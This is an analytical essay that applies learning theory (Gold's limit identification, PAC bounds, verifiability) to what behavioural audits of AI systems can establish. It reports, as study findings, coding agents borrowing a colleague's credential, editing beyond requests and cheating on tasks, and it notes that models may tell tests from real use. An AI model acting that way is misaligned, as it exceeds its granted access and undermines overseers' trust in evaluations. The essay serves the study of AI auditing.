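# Convergence in the limit and finite-sample PAC guarantees as standards for behavioural audits

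## What a behavioural audit is, and two standards for judging one

In a behavioural audit, someone gives an AI system inputs, observes its outputs, and draws a conclusion about how it behaves. Developers audit their own models before release, and outsiders increasingly do so as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Evaluators with that much access see a lot besides outputs, but an audit is behavioural to the extent that its evidence consists of what the system did in response to inputs.

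According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it, and calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on tests someone built. Each test addresses the narrow question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?", but the decision to deploy concerns inputs that nobody has specified yet. The auditor therefore needs to know how to infer behaviour on untried inputs from finitely many observations, and what counts as getting that inference right.

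Learning theory, the mathematical study of inference from examples, has two well-developed accounts of what it means for an investigator to succeed. *Identification in the limit*, which E. Mark Gold introduced in the 1960s, requires that the investigator's conjectures eventually become right and stay right. *Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, requires that, after a stated number of examples, the investigator's conclusion very probably errs on only a small share of inputs drawn in the same way as the examples. Neither Gold nor Valiant had the safety testing of AI systems in mind, and their standards leave out things that matter for it.

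### What an auditor does

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, looked for coding agents that go beyond what the user asked. Their method uses three language models. The *target* is the system under audit. The *auditor* plays the user and makes up the results that the target's tools return, and the *judge* reads the transcript and decides whether the misbehaviour occurred. Each audit starts from a real coding session, cut off at the end of a turn. The auditor continues the session for at most three exchanges and steers it towards one of three situations. In the first, the target has to submit code, its own credential fails, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. In the second, the file that the target must edit is write-protected. In the third, the user asks questions but never requests a change, so any change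 is an overreach.

Running 100 sessions for each combination of three situations and three target models gave 900 audits. The share in which the judge found the misbehaviour ranged from 1% to 94% and depended more on the situation than on the model. Targets borrowed the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100.

A *probe* is one input to the system together with the output that the auditor observes, and *m* is the number of probes. In Lim and Neo's work, one continued session is best treated as one probe. The input is the old session and the new situation, and the output is everything the target then does. This is a simplification, because the auditor's later turns respond to the target. Counted this way, each target model received 300 probes.

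Those 300 probes establish what the model did in 300 sessions. Everybody wants to know more than that, and the developers are open about the gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* starts by acknowledging that nobody can put a model into every possible environment, so evaluators rely on proxies. It treats how well the measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research problem.

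### Why untried inputs stay open

More probes narrow the gap without closing it. Edward F. Moore proved a version of this in 1956 for very simple machines, which have finitely many internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Fields (2012), in *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem*, explains that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have produced the same results but that a different experiment would tell apart from the original. This is because the recorded transitions may be the machine's whole rule or only part of the rule of a larger machine, with states the experiment never reached. Observation can therefore establish a minimum number of states but not a maximum.

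Applied to an audit, Moore's result means that a run of good behaviour shows that the system can behave well, but leaves open whether it would behave differently on untried inputs. Fields notes that one can still build a model of the machine and use it to design further experiments, but cannot treat the model as known to be complete.

The auditor therefore has to assume something. A *rule* is a description of which inputs make the system misbehave, and the system's *trigger set* is the set of inputs that the true rule picks out. The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that the auditor treats as possible. If the class is small, the auditor can learn a lot from a few probes, because each result eliminates a large share of the rules. But the class is the auditor's assumption, and the true rule may lie outside it. In that case, the auditor can reach a confident but wrong conclusion that agrees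 with every probe made so far.

An audit can fail even with a correct hypothesis class if all the probes come from one part of the input space. Suppose an auditor writes every probe in English, and the class contains two rules that agree on all English inputs but differ on Korean ones. No number of English probes will separate them. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), a paper on controlled tests of reasoning in language models, proves for finite classes that when two candidate behaviours agree on every input the test covers but differ in the quantity the tester wants to know, only wider coverage helps, however much data the tester collects.

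### Where the probes come from

Coverage depends on how the auditor picks inputs. The *test distribution* is the distribution from which the auditor draws inputs. The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. Audit reports often conflate the two, though they are hardly ever the same.

Lim and Neo's sampling shows how the test distribution can differ from real use even when researchers are careful. They drew their sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions. They kept only sessions with English prompts in which the agent had written all of the code, and dropped those already labelled for misaligned behaviour, which left 716. They then took 100 in rotation across code repositories, because a purely random draw would have taken about 30 from a single project. The rotation was sensible because it spread the probes over more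 kinds of work, but it also moved the test distribution away from SWE-Chat, which itself covers only part of what coding agents do. The researchers also chose the three situations themselves. The rate of 1 to 6 in 100 for borrowed credentials applies to sessions where a colleague's credential was available and the target's own had just failed, and the audit did not measure how often that happens at work.

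Lim and Neo did measure realism. If a model can tell a test from real work, test inputs differ from deployment inputs in a way that may well change its behaviour. They had a language model compare transcripts with genuine sessions and pick which looked more real. The continued sessions won 42% of the time, the genuine sessions they continued from won 43%, and audits built from scratch won 29%. That is good evidence that the continuations read like real sessions, at least to a language model, but it is not evidence about the frequencies.

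Watching the system in actual use does not settle the matter either. OpenAI monitors its models on internal work, but notes that this work reflects its own researchers' habits and may not carry over to other settings. It also notes that rare failures can take prolonged observation to find. Users and their tasks change too, so the deployment distribution shifts over time.

### Gold's standard: conjectures that settle

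The abstract of Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, starts with a class of possible languages and a method of presenting information about an unknown one. The problem is whether that information is sufficient to determine which language it is. A language here is a set of strings. At each step the learner receives one unit of information and makes a guess, and the process goes on forever. The class is learnable if there is a guessing algorithm such that, whichever language in the class is the true one, all guesses after some finite time are the same and correct.

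In an audit, inputs correspond to Gold's strings and the trigger set corresponds to his language. Gold distinguished a *text*, which lists only strings that belong to the language, from an *informant*, which goes through all strings and labels each as in or out. An auditor who can judge any output has something close to an informant, and can also choose the order of the inputs. In both cases Gold assumed that every relevant string eventually appears. This is an *exposure assumption*, an assumption about which inputs the auditor will see, and for a system with infinitely many possible inputs, meeting it would require an audit that never ends.

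Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, a set of lecture notes from Berkeley, presents the model as a guessing game about a set of numbers. The teacher reveals that 6 is in the set, and the learner guesses the set containing only 6. After 18, the learner switches to the multiples of 6, and keeps that guess after 60. The next number is 14, so the learner switches to the even numbers, and keeps that guess after 1002. The teacher never confirms a guess, and before 14 appeared, the multiples of 6 looked as settled as the even numbers do now.

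Gold asked what information suffices in principle, and the researchers who took up his question were thinking of children. Children hear plenty of correct sentences but are seldom told which sentences are wrong, so something must keep them from settling on a grammar that allows too much. Johnson (2004) describes how participants in the debate over innate knowledge of language came to treat Gold's result as the mathematical form of that argument. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) surveys recent work on the theory, including a version by Charikar and colleagues in which the learner may name a short list of candidates and succeeds if the correct one is on it.

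### Valiant's standard: error within stated bounds

Gold's learner gains no information from repeated examples. Shafer illustrates this with a colleague, Bob, who eats in a cafeteria that serves pasta, soup and salad. Anyone who had watched Bob choose pasta or soup a million times would doubt that he will order salad tomorrow, but in Gold's framework those million lunches carry no more information than one pasta and one soup. The framework also sets no limit on the time or data a learner may use. Shafer presents PAC learning as the answer to both complaints.

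In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. His learner receives random positive examples of the concept, drawn from a fixed distribution that it need not know. It can also query an *oracle* to find out whether any given input falls under the concept. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it produces a recognition program that is nearly right. In the cases Valiant treated, the program never accepts an input outside the concept, and it misses at most a small fraction of the positive examples, weighted by how often they occur.

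The general form of the guarantee uses two small numbers, where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the allowed chance that the actual rate exceeds ε. A *PAC guarantee* means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the conclusion is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the sampled distribution.

Valiant explained the idea with an urn of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, you learn almost nothing about the rest from a small sample. But if you know a limit on the number of types, you can work out beforehand how large a sample you need for a more than 99% chance of including the types of all but 1% of the marbles. This holds however common or rare each type is. The 1% is a share of marbles, not of types, so the sample can still miss a great many rare types.

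Missing very unusual cases was harmless for Valiant's purposes. He wanted to explain how people learn and to help build machines that learn. One of his examples was recognising tables, and a learner can know what a table is and still fail to recognise a very unusual one. Such misses matter more in an audit, because a very unusual failure may be what the audit was meant to find.

The auditor is also worse off than Valiant's learner because it usually has no supply of typical failures to use as positive examples. It does have an oracle, since anyone with access to the system can try an input and see the result. But Valiant noted that if a concept is true of only one fully specified input, a learner without positive examples would need an exponential search or a more powerful oracle to find it.

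### An example with twenty features

Suppose that twenty yes/no features describe every input to a system, such as whether the user writes in English, whether the agent can change files, and whether a colleague's credential is within reach. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. The system misbehaves exactly when twelve of the features have specific values. The other eight make no difference, so the trigger set contains 2⁸ = 256 inputs, or 1 in 4,096.

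The auditor does not know that twelve features matter, or which ones. The hypothesis class contains every rule of the same form, in which each feature must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. There are 3²⁰ such rules, about 3.5 billion, and the auditor adds the hypothesis that the system never misbehaves. Zeugmann (2005), in *From Learning in the Limit to Stochastic Finite Learning*, calls a rule of this form a *monomial*, and learning theorists have studied the class closely.

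For now, we assume that outputs are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and that the auditor's verdicts are correct. Real language models usually vary from run to run. Lim and Neo ran each set-up once, so a clean transcript in their data does not show that a second run would have been clean. The example is also small enough that an auditor with a fast machine could try all million inputs and have nothing left to infer. An auditor could not do this for a system that accepts arbitrary text.

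Suppose the auditor has made 900 different probes and seen no misbehaviour. That leaves 1,047,676 inputs untried. For each one, the hypothesis class contains a rule that fixes all twenty features and makes only that input a trigger. So any untried input could still be a trigger, despite the strong assumption about what rules look like.

Gold's standard gives this auditor no *stopping signal*, a point at which the method can correctly announce that its conjecture is final. The auditor can conjecture that the system never misbehaves, revise that conjecture when a probe finds misbehaviour, and be sure of ending up right if every input is eventually tried. But while some inputs remain untried, the auditor cannot tell from a clean record whether the conjecture is final or the next probe will refute it. Zeugmann notes that in limit learning generally, one never knows whether the learner has already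 converged, and that this uncertainty may be prohibitive in applications.

Valiant's standard lets the auditor stop after a number of probes fixed in advance, but the guarantee holds only for the distribution they were drawn from. If the auditor draws all inputs with equal probability, the trigger set has probability 1/4,096 under the test distribution. With a tolerance of ε = 1/1,000, the conclusion that the system never misbehaves then counts as approximately correct, although 256 inputs trigger misbehaviour. If a customer uses the system almost entirely in the setting that the twelve features describe, the trigger set's probability under the deployment distribution would be close to 1, but the auditor's sample, its clean results and the guarantee would be unchanged.

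## Deciding what the audit is to establish

The auditor in the twenty-feature example has 900 clean probes and has yet to decide what to claim on the strength of them. Suppose that X is the misbehaviour in question and D is a stated distribution of inputs. The finding could take any of these forms:

- The system sometimes does X.
- The system never does X.
- The system does X on at most 0.1% of inputs from D.
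- The system does X exactly when rule R applies.

The auditor should choose the claim before the method, because the form of the claim determines which guarantee the auditor can offer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly treats a benchmark score and a claim about failures in operation as answers to different questions. Anyone making the second kind of claim has to define the service, the measure of failure and the unit of assessment, which might be a task, a conversation or an hour of service. The choice of unit alone can change the failure rate a lot. A system that fails on 0.1% of its answers, independently each time, fails at least once in about 5% of fifty-answer conversations.

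### Verifiable and refutable claims

Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, classifies claims by what finite evidence can establish about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), last revised in June 2026, starts with an ornithologist who examines ravens one by one to find out whether all ravens are black. A single white raven settles the question, but a run of black ravens never does, because the next one could be white.

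A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is correct, the investigator eventually makes observations that rule out every alternative. It is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, the investigator eventually makes observations that rule it out. For example, "some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable. A hypothesis is verifiable exactly when its negation is refutable, so "all ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. Whether a hypothesis is verifiable or refutable depends on which alternatives the investigator takes seriously.

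The claim "The system sometimes does X" is verifiable, since one instance proves it. Even Lim and Neo's lowest count, one borrowed credential in 100 sessions, is enough to show that the model sometimes borrows one. But the proof depends on that session being judged correctly. If a judge wrongly flags one innocent session in a hundred, a single flagged session out of 100 shows very little.

The claim "the system never does X" is refutable but not verifiable. Genin and Kelly (2017) give a parallel from computing in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*. Someone watching an unknown program run can verify that it will halt, but not that it will run forever. They also show that a method that never errs cannot lead to belief in an unverifiable hypothesis. An auditor who wants to be able to conclude that a system never does X must therefore accept some risk of being wrong.

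The ornithologist can handle that risk in two ways. A bold ornithologist concludes from the first black raven that all ravens are black, and keeps to this until a white one turns up. A sceptical ornithologist draws no conclusion unless a white one turns up. The sceptic makes no mistakes, but never answers the question if all ravens are black. Auditors make the same choice when they word a finding. "We observed no instance of X" is the sceptic's report, and it is true whatever the system does elsewhere. "The system does not do X" is the bold report, and the one that a person deciding on deployment would prefer.

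Refuting the claim "the system never does X" also requires the assumption that the auditor would eventually try an input that triggers X, if any exists. If the model does X only in Korean, English probes will never refute the claim. Similarly, the Encyclopedia's hypothesis is strictly about *observed* ravens, since some white ravens might stay hidden forever.

Some suspicions are hard to dispel for a related reason. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model behaves well on its release tests but misbehaves on some other input. A failure on the release tests would contradict this suspicion, so it is falsifiable in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, which requires only that a claim could conflict with some possible observation. But if the model behaves well everywhere, no finite number of clean probes can rule the suspicion out, so it is not refutable by the definition above.

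An auditor who tried every input in the twenty-feature example would verify that the system never produces X, but only because the system's outputs are deterministic. If the same input can give different outputs, one that has produced good behaviour a thousand times may still produce X on the next run, so the auditor cannot verify "never" even for that one input.

### Claims about an exact rule

"The system does X exactly when R applies" combines two universal claims, that the system always does X where R applies and that it never does X elsewhere. One mismatch refutes it, but whether anything can verify it depends on the hypothesis class.

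The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain time t and blue otherwise. Suppose the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green, or that all are grue for some value of t. The first blue emerald then verifies one of the grue hypotheses, because no other possibility fits the observations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*, Oliver Schulte states the assumption behind this, that no sequence of observations goes from green to blue and back to green. An auditor could similarly assume that a model either behaves well forever or turns bad on some date and stays bad. The first failure would then reveal the model's whole pattern of behaviour, but if the model might also recover, it would show only that the model failed once.

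Suppose the auditor in the twenty-feature example has found one input that triggers misbehaviour. The auditor can then change that input's features one at a time, which takes twenty more probes. If changing a feature stops the misbehaviour, that feature is part of the rule; otherwise it is irrelevant. Only one rule in the hypothesis class fits all 21 results, so the auditor has proved "exactly when R", provided the true rule is in the class.

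If the class also allows two separate combinations of features, either of which triggers X, the same evidence no longer proves the claim. The rule R covers 256 inputs, which leaves 1,048,320 outside it. The auditor has tried only twelve of those, and any of the others could belong to a second trigger.

### What an investigator can get right in the limit

Some hypotheses are neither verifiable nor refutable. The Encyclopedia's example is a choice between "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black". Any finite record of swans fits both. If the record has a hundred white swans and fifty black ones, either group could be the exceptions. An auditor faces a similar question if a developer keeps correcting a system that will eventually either never do X or always do it.

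An investigator can still end up with the right answer, provided that one of the two hypotheses is true. The investigator starts with either hypothesis and switches whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. If all but finitely many swans are white, the black ones eventually run out. The white share then rises above 70% and stays there, so the investigator settles on white.

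A *characterisation theorem* describes exactly when this kind of success is possible. If exactly one hypothesis in a finite or countably infinite set is correct, there is a method that identifies it in the limit if and only if every hypothesis in the set is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable ones. A countable disjunction is a series of alternatives joined by "or" that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. "All but finitely many swans are white" is one, because it means "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three are", and so on without end. Each alternative is refutable because, for example, if "at most three swans are black" is false, a fourth black swan will turn up.

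The condition is sufficient because an auditor can put the refutable alternatives from all the hypotheses into one numbered list and, at each step, conjecture the hypothesis that the first alternative not yet refuted belongs to. Some alternative on the list is true. The evidence eventually refutes every false alternative listed before the first true one, and from then on the conjecture is right and never changes.

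The condition is also necessary. Suppose some method identifies the right hypothesis. Then a hypothesis H is correct exactly when, for some number n, the method conjectures H at every step from n onwards. For each n this claim is refutable, since it is false if the method conjectures anything else at step n or later. H is therefore the disjunction of these claims.

Both "never" and "sometimes" pass the test. "Never" is itself refutable, and "sometimes" divides into cases where the first failure comes at probe 1, at probe 2, and so on, each of which the auditor can check. An auditor who would eventually try every input can therefore answer this question correctly in the limit.

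Other questions fail the test. Without the assumption that the system ends up either always or never doing X, no method identifies whether it will do X finitely or infinitely many times. A system could behave well until the auditor concludes that the failures are over, fail once, and then behave well until the auditor reaches that conclusion again, and so on. If the auditor keeps reaching that conclusion, the failures never end, and the auditor never settles on the right answer. If the auditor eventually stops reaching it, the failures are over, but the auditor never settles on that answer either. A developer who wants to know whether a series of failures will end therefore needs some knowledge of the system beyond its record.

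"The system misbehaves on exactly three inputs" combines a verifiable claim, that there are at least three such inputs, with a refutable one, that there are at most three. Once the auditor has found three, the remaining claim is that the system never misbehaves on any other input.

### Claims about a rate

No finite sample strictly contradicts the claim that a system does X on at most 0.1% of inputs from D. A system with a true rate of 0.1% could do X on all 900 of 900 random probes, though this is extremely unlikely. Genin and Kelly therefore replace certainty with a limit on the chance of error. They call a hypothesis *verifiable in chance* if, for every δ above zero, there is a series of tests, one for each number of probes m, that meets two conditions. If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the test accepts it is at most δ at every m. If the hypothesis is true, that chance approaches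 1 as m grows.

This definition resembles Valiant's standard in limiting the chance of error at every finite number of probes, and Gold's in setting no deadline by which the tests must accept a true hypothesis.

Genin and Kelly's main theorem implies that a hypothesis about a single unknown rate is verifiable in chance if and only if it leaves a margin around every rate it includes. "Below 0.1%" leaves such a margin, because any rate below 0.1% can be raised slightly and still be below 0.1%. "At most 0.1%" does not, because it includes 0.1% itself but nothing higher. Samples from a system with a rate of exactly 0.1% look almost the same as samples from one with a rate of 0.1001%, so a test that seldom accepts the hypothesis at 0.1001% cannot reliably accept it at 0.1%. "Exactly zero" has the same problem, since there are positive rates as close to zero as you like. "At most 0.1%" and "exactly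 zero" are therefore refutable in chance but not verifiable.

This hardly matters in practice for the 0.1% claim, because the auditor can test for "below 0.1%" instead, using more probes the closer the true rate is to 0.1%. It matters a great deal for a claim of zero, because there is no lower rate to test for. Random sampling cannot verify "never" in this sense, even if the auditor accepts a large chance of error, although it can support "rarely" with whatever small chance of error the auditor chooses.

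The theory also assumes that the probes are independent draws from D. A rate with no stated distribution is an unfinished claim.

### Why an average cannot stand in for "every"

A rate is an average over inputs, and systems with the same average can behave very differently. The startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on a task instead of completing it as instructed. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the tested models, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. If the scenarios count equally, a model with that average might cheat about once in 125 attempts in every scenario, or once in five attempts in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference matters to someone whose work resembles that one scenario.

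Gray Swan also warns that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so a small rate of cheating adds up. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats at 0.8% of them has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between being right on average and being right every time. It has 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each,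 for a total of sixteen correct answers.

On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% on the strictest score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

The strict scores could not have been calculated from the single-try scores. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on both, got 97.8% on single tries, so about 2.2% of its answers were wrong. If no family had contained more than one wrong answer, the model would have passed about 65% of families. If the errors had all fallen in families where every answer was wrong, it would have passed 97.8%. Independent errors would have given a pass rate of 0.978 to the power of 16, or about 70%. The actual rate was 92.4%, so the errors were heavily concentrated in a few families. This is good for most users, but a user who needs one of those few tasks can expect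 the model to fail at it repeatedly.

The exam combines two kinds of consistency that *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures separately. *Sampling stability* is whether a model's choices stay the same across repeated runs of the same prompt, and *perturbation stability* is whether they do so when irrelevant details of the prompt change. An audit claim that uses the word "every" should specify both, since a model could pass on every run of one wording and fail on another.

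Even the strict score does not establish "every" in the sense a safety claim would need. A model that gives sixteen correct answers could still fail on a seventeenth attempt or a fifth variant, and 92.4% is itself an average over families. The families are also not a random sample of everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores are strong evidence that a high average can hide inconsistency, but they do not measure how often models make mistakes on ordinary requests.

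The table lists the most that finitely many probes can achieve for each form of claim, assuming the verdicts are correct and there are too many possible inputs to try them all.

| Claim | Strongest result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The system gave the right answer in these sixteen attempts | Proof or refutation, from the record itself | Nothing further |
| The system sometimes does X | Proof, from one instance | Nothing further |
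| The system never does X | Refutation, from one instance; otherwise a conjecture that may be wrong | The conjecture is right in the limit only if the auditor would eventually reach a trigger, should one exist |
| The system does X on at most 0.1% of inputs from D | A conclusion with at most a chance δ of error, if the true rate is below 0.1% | Probes are independent draws from D |
| The system does X exactly when R applies | Proof, if no other rule in the hypothesis class fits the record; refutation, from one mismatch | For proof, the true rule is in the hypothesis class |
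| The system does X only finitely many times | Neither proof nor refutation; a conjecture that is right in the limit | The system ends up either always or never doing X |

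## Identifying a rule in the limit, with no signal to stop

An auditor who wants to learn the exact rule for when a system misbehaves needs a method for conjecturing that rule from a growing record of probes. In Gold's model, one simple method eventually gets the rule right for a very wide range of hypothesis classes, but the auditor generally cannot tell when it has done so. We still assume that outputs are deterministic and that the auditor's verdicts are correct.

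### What the definition requires

The possible inputs are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. A rule h labels an input 1 if the system misbehaves on it and 0 if it does not. After m probes, the auditor has a record of m inputs with their labels. A *learner* is any function that takes such a record and returns a conjecture.

The learner receives an endless sequence of probes in which every input appears at least once, with its label under h. It *identifies h in the limit* if, for every such sequence, there is a number n such that it conjectures h after n probes and after every later probe. Zeugmann calls the smallest such n the stage of convergence. This stage can vary with the rule and with the order of the inputs, and the definition puts no limit on its size. The learner identifies a hypothesis class in the limit if it identifies every rule in the class.

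The definition sets a real requirement only for classes with more than one rule. Johnson (2004) points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that any single language is trivially learnable, because a learner that always guesses it is right from the start. Similarly, an auditor who declares every system safe without probing any of them identifies the rule "never misbehaves" perfectly. The difficulty is that the same auditor must also succeed when some other rule is true.

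### A learner that works down a list

The method requires that the auditor can list the rules in the hypothesis class as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and can compute the label that any listed rule gives to any input. Zeugmann calls a class with both properties *indexable*. After each probe, the learner goes down the list and conjectures the first rule that agrees with the whole record. Gold called this strategy *identification by enumeration*.

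This works for the same reason that the numbered list of refutable alternatives works in the characterisation theorem. Each rule listed before the true one differs from it on at least one input, and every input eventually appears with its label. Only finitely many rules come before the true one, so after some finite number of probes they all conflict with the record, and from then on the learner conjectures the true rule.

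If the true rule is missing from the list, every listed rule eventually fails, so the learner either keeps changing its conjecture or runs out of rules. If some input never appears, the learner may permanently settle on a rule that is wrong about that input.

Very large classes are indexable. *The Functions of Finite Support* (Freivalds, Kinber and Smith, 1997) describes a list of all the functions that a program can compute in linear time, which grows in proportion to the input. Each entry pairs a program with a linear time limit. An auditor who used such a list would cover every trigger that a program can check in linear time, such as a secret password anywhere in the prompt. Extending the list to exponential time changes only the time limits, but checking a rule against the record can then take vastly longer. The proof of convergence doesn't account for this extra time or for the number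 of wrong rules that come before the right one, which could be about 3.5 billion in the twenty-feature example.

A learner that has converged on the right rule knows which inputs cause misbehaviour, but not why. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a similar problem about the human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that no amount of evidence about how normal and brain-damaged people respond to stimuli could distinguish between some of the ways the mind's modules might be connected. Jeffrey Bub then showed that complete behavioural evidence would be enough if the connections met certain restrictive assumptions. An auditor who wants to know the mechanism behind a failure needs similar assumptions, or evidence from inside the system.

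### Why the learner cannot announce that it has finished

The 900 clean probes in the twenty-feature example did not rule out misbehaviour on any untried input. The same reasoning proves in general that there is no stopping signal. Consider a system with infinitely many inputs, and a hypothesis class that contains "never misbehaves" and, for each input x, the rule "misbehaves only on x".

Suppose a system never misbehaves and, after m clean probes, a method announces this as its final conjecture. The method would falsely make the same announcement about a system that misbehaves only on some input x the auditor has not tried, because that system would have produced the same m outputs. A method that never makes a false announcement therefore makes none when the system is well behaved. Choosing each probe based on earlier results does not help, because the two systems give the same results and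 so lead to the same choices.

In some classes, finding a failure would let the auditor stop, but in others the auditor can't know whether to stop even after finding many. Freivalds and colleagues study functions that are zero on all but finitely many inputs, which in an audit correspond to systems with finitely many triggers. Their learner keeps a table of the nonzero values found so far and conjectures that the function is zero everywhere else. Its conjecture changes only when it finds a new nonzero value, which happens finitely often, and after the last change the table contains every nonzero value. An organisation that keeps a log of known failures and treats everything else as safe is using this learner. If it eventually tries every input, its log will at some point be complete, but it won't know when, because any untried input could still fail.

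Any learner for this class must also have enough memory to keep its entire record. As Freivalds and colleagues explain, a learner with too little memory would reach the same state after two different records, and so give the same answer for two different functions. An auditor who wants the exact rule therefore cannot replace the log with a pass rate. The class is easy to identify in the limit, but no sample size fixed in advance gives a PAC guarantee for every rule in it and every distribution.

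Learning theorists call a learner *self-monitoring* if, whenever it identifies its target, it signals exactly once and never changes its conjecture afterwards. By a standard theorem, no self-monitoring learner identifies the class of all finite sets, although an ordinary learner does so easily. The theorem applies to learners that see only members of the target set. If a self-monitoring learner for this class keeps seeing only the number 1, it must eventually signal and settle on {1}, because {1} is in the class. If 2 then appears, the learner can no longer switch to {1, 2}. For learners that see labelled inputs, the argument about an untried x replaces this one.

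Some classes do allow a signal to stop. Gold's 1967 paper contrasts identification in the limit with two stronger standards. *Fixed-time identification* requires the learner to be right after a number of steps specified in advance, and *finite identification* requires it to announce a correct answer after finitely many steps. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* defines finite identification as allowing the learner exactly one guess, which must be correct. Trying all 1,048,576 inputs in the twenty-feature example meets the fixed-time standard. An auditor can stop sooner and meet the finite standard if only one rule in the class still fits the record.

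### When the auditor sees only failures

An auditor who relies on incident reports has less information than one who can probe the system. Users report failures, but hardly anyone reports every input that the system handled well. At best, such a record is what Gold called a text, in which every failure eventually appears but no input is ever labelled "safe".

An agent might wrongly accept expired credentials. Its rule could be to accept those up to one day out of date, up to two days, or up to any other fixed number of days. It could also accept any expired credential. Reports come in of accepted credentials that were three days out of date, then one, then ten.

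No learner identifies this class from reports alone. Gold's theorem, in Johnson's version, covers any class that contains an endless chain of languages, each of which includes the previous one and more, together with the language that combines them all. The proof constructs a sequence of reports to defeat whatever learner the auditor uses:

1. Report only one-day-old expiries until the learner conjectures a one-day limit. If it never does, it has failed on that rule.
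2. Otherwise, report both one-day and two-day expiries until it conjectures a two-day limit. Keep raising the limit in this way, repeating the earlier reports each time.
3. If the learner gets stuck at some limit, it has failed on the rule with that limit. If it never gets stuck, the reports eventually include expiries of every age, so the true rule is "any expired credential", but the learner changes its conjecture forever.

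A rule that is too broad fits every report, so once the auditor conjectures "any expired credential", no further failure can contradict it. An auditor who always conjectures the narrowest rule that fits avoids this mistake and settles on the right answer if there is a limit, but never settles if there is none. An auditor who can make probes avoids both problems by presenting an eleven-day-old credential and seeing whether the agent rejects it.

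Johnson wrote partly to correct misreadings of the theorem. Complicated languages can still be learnable. Even an infinite class of them is easy to learn if no two share a sentence, because the first sentence identifies the language. The theorem also applies to learners that are biased or that don't test every possible hypothesis. For example, an auditor might assume a ten-day limit if the next 1,000 reports contain no older credentials. Johnson discusses a very similar rule of thumb, and the theorem covers it. The rule could still be sensible if the auditor knew how often older credentials come up, but that requires a further assumption about how the reports arise.

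Reports are enough for some classes, including the one in the twenty-feature example. After the first report, the auditor conjectures that all twenty features must have the values they had in that input. When a later report shows a failure with a different value for one of them, the auditor drops that feature from the rule. After at most eight revisions, only the twelve relevant features remain. But the auditor has to wait for users to vary the other eight. Until they do, the auditor can't tell whether a feature still in the rule matters or just happened to have the same value in every report.

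### Before and after the first failure

An auditor who can choose probes can vary the features directly instead of waiting for users to do so. In the twenty-feature example, the learner conjectures "never misbehaves" until the first failure. It then changes one feature of the failing input at a time and has the exact rule after twenty probes.

Finding the first failure takes almost all the work. A rule covers an input if, for each of the twenty features, it either requires the input's value or ignores the feature. Any given input is therefore covered by 2²⁰ of the 3²⁰ rules, or about 0.03%. A clean probe eliminates at most these rules. A failure eliminates all the others, and each of the next twenty probes halves the number that remain, until only one is left.

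If the first failure comes at probe T, the learner can announce its final answer after probe T + 20, provided the true rule is in the class. T depends on the order of the probes. An auditor who never repeats an input could still try all 1,048,320 harmless ones before reaching any of the 256 triggers. At one probe a second, that would take about twelve days, while the 20 probes after the first failure would take only twenty seconds. If the system accepts arbitrary text, T has no upper limit.

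### The objection that anything goes in the short run

Every audit stops after finitely many probes, but identification in the limit does not constrain what the learner conjectures at any given stage. According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a well-known form of this objection in 1991, arguing that convergence in the long run is compatible with any crazy behaviour in the short run. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) reports that Rudolf Carnap had raised a similar worry in 1945 about Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction.

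An auditor could report for the first million probes, whatever the results, that the system misbehaves whenever a prompt mentions Tuesday, and then switch to the enumeration learner. This auditor would still fully meet Gold's standard, because the method identifies the same class in the limit as using the enumeration learner from the start. But a developer who decided on release after 10,000 probes would be relying on a worthless report.

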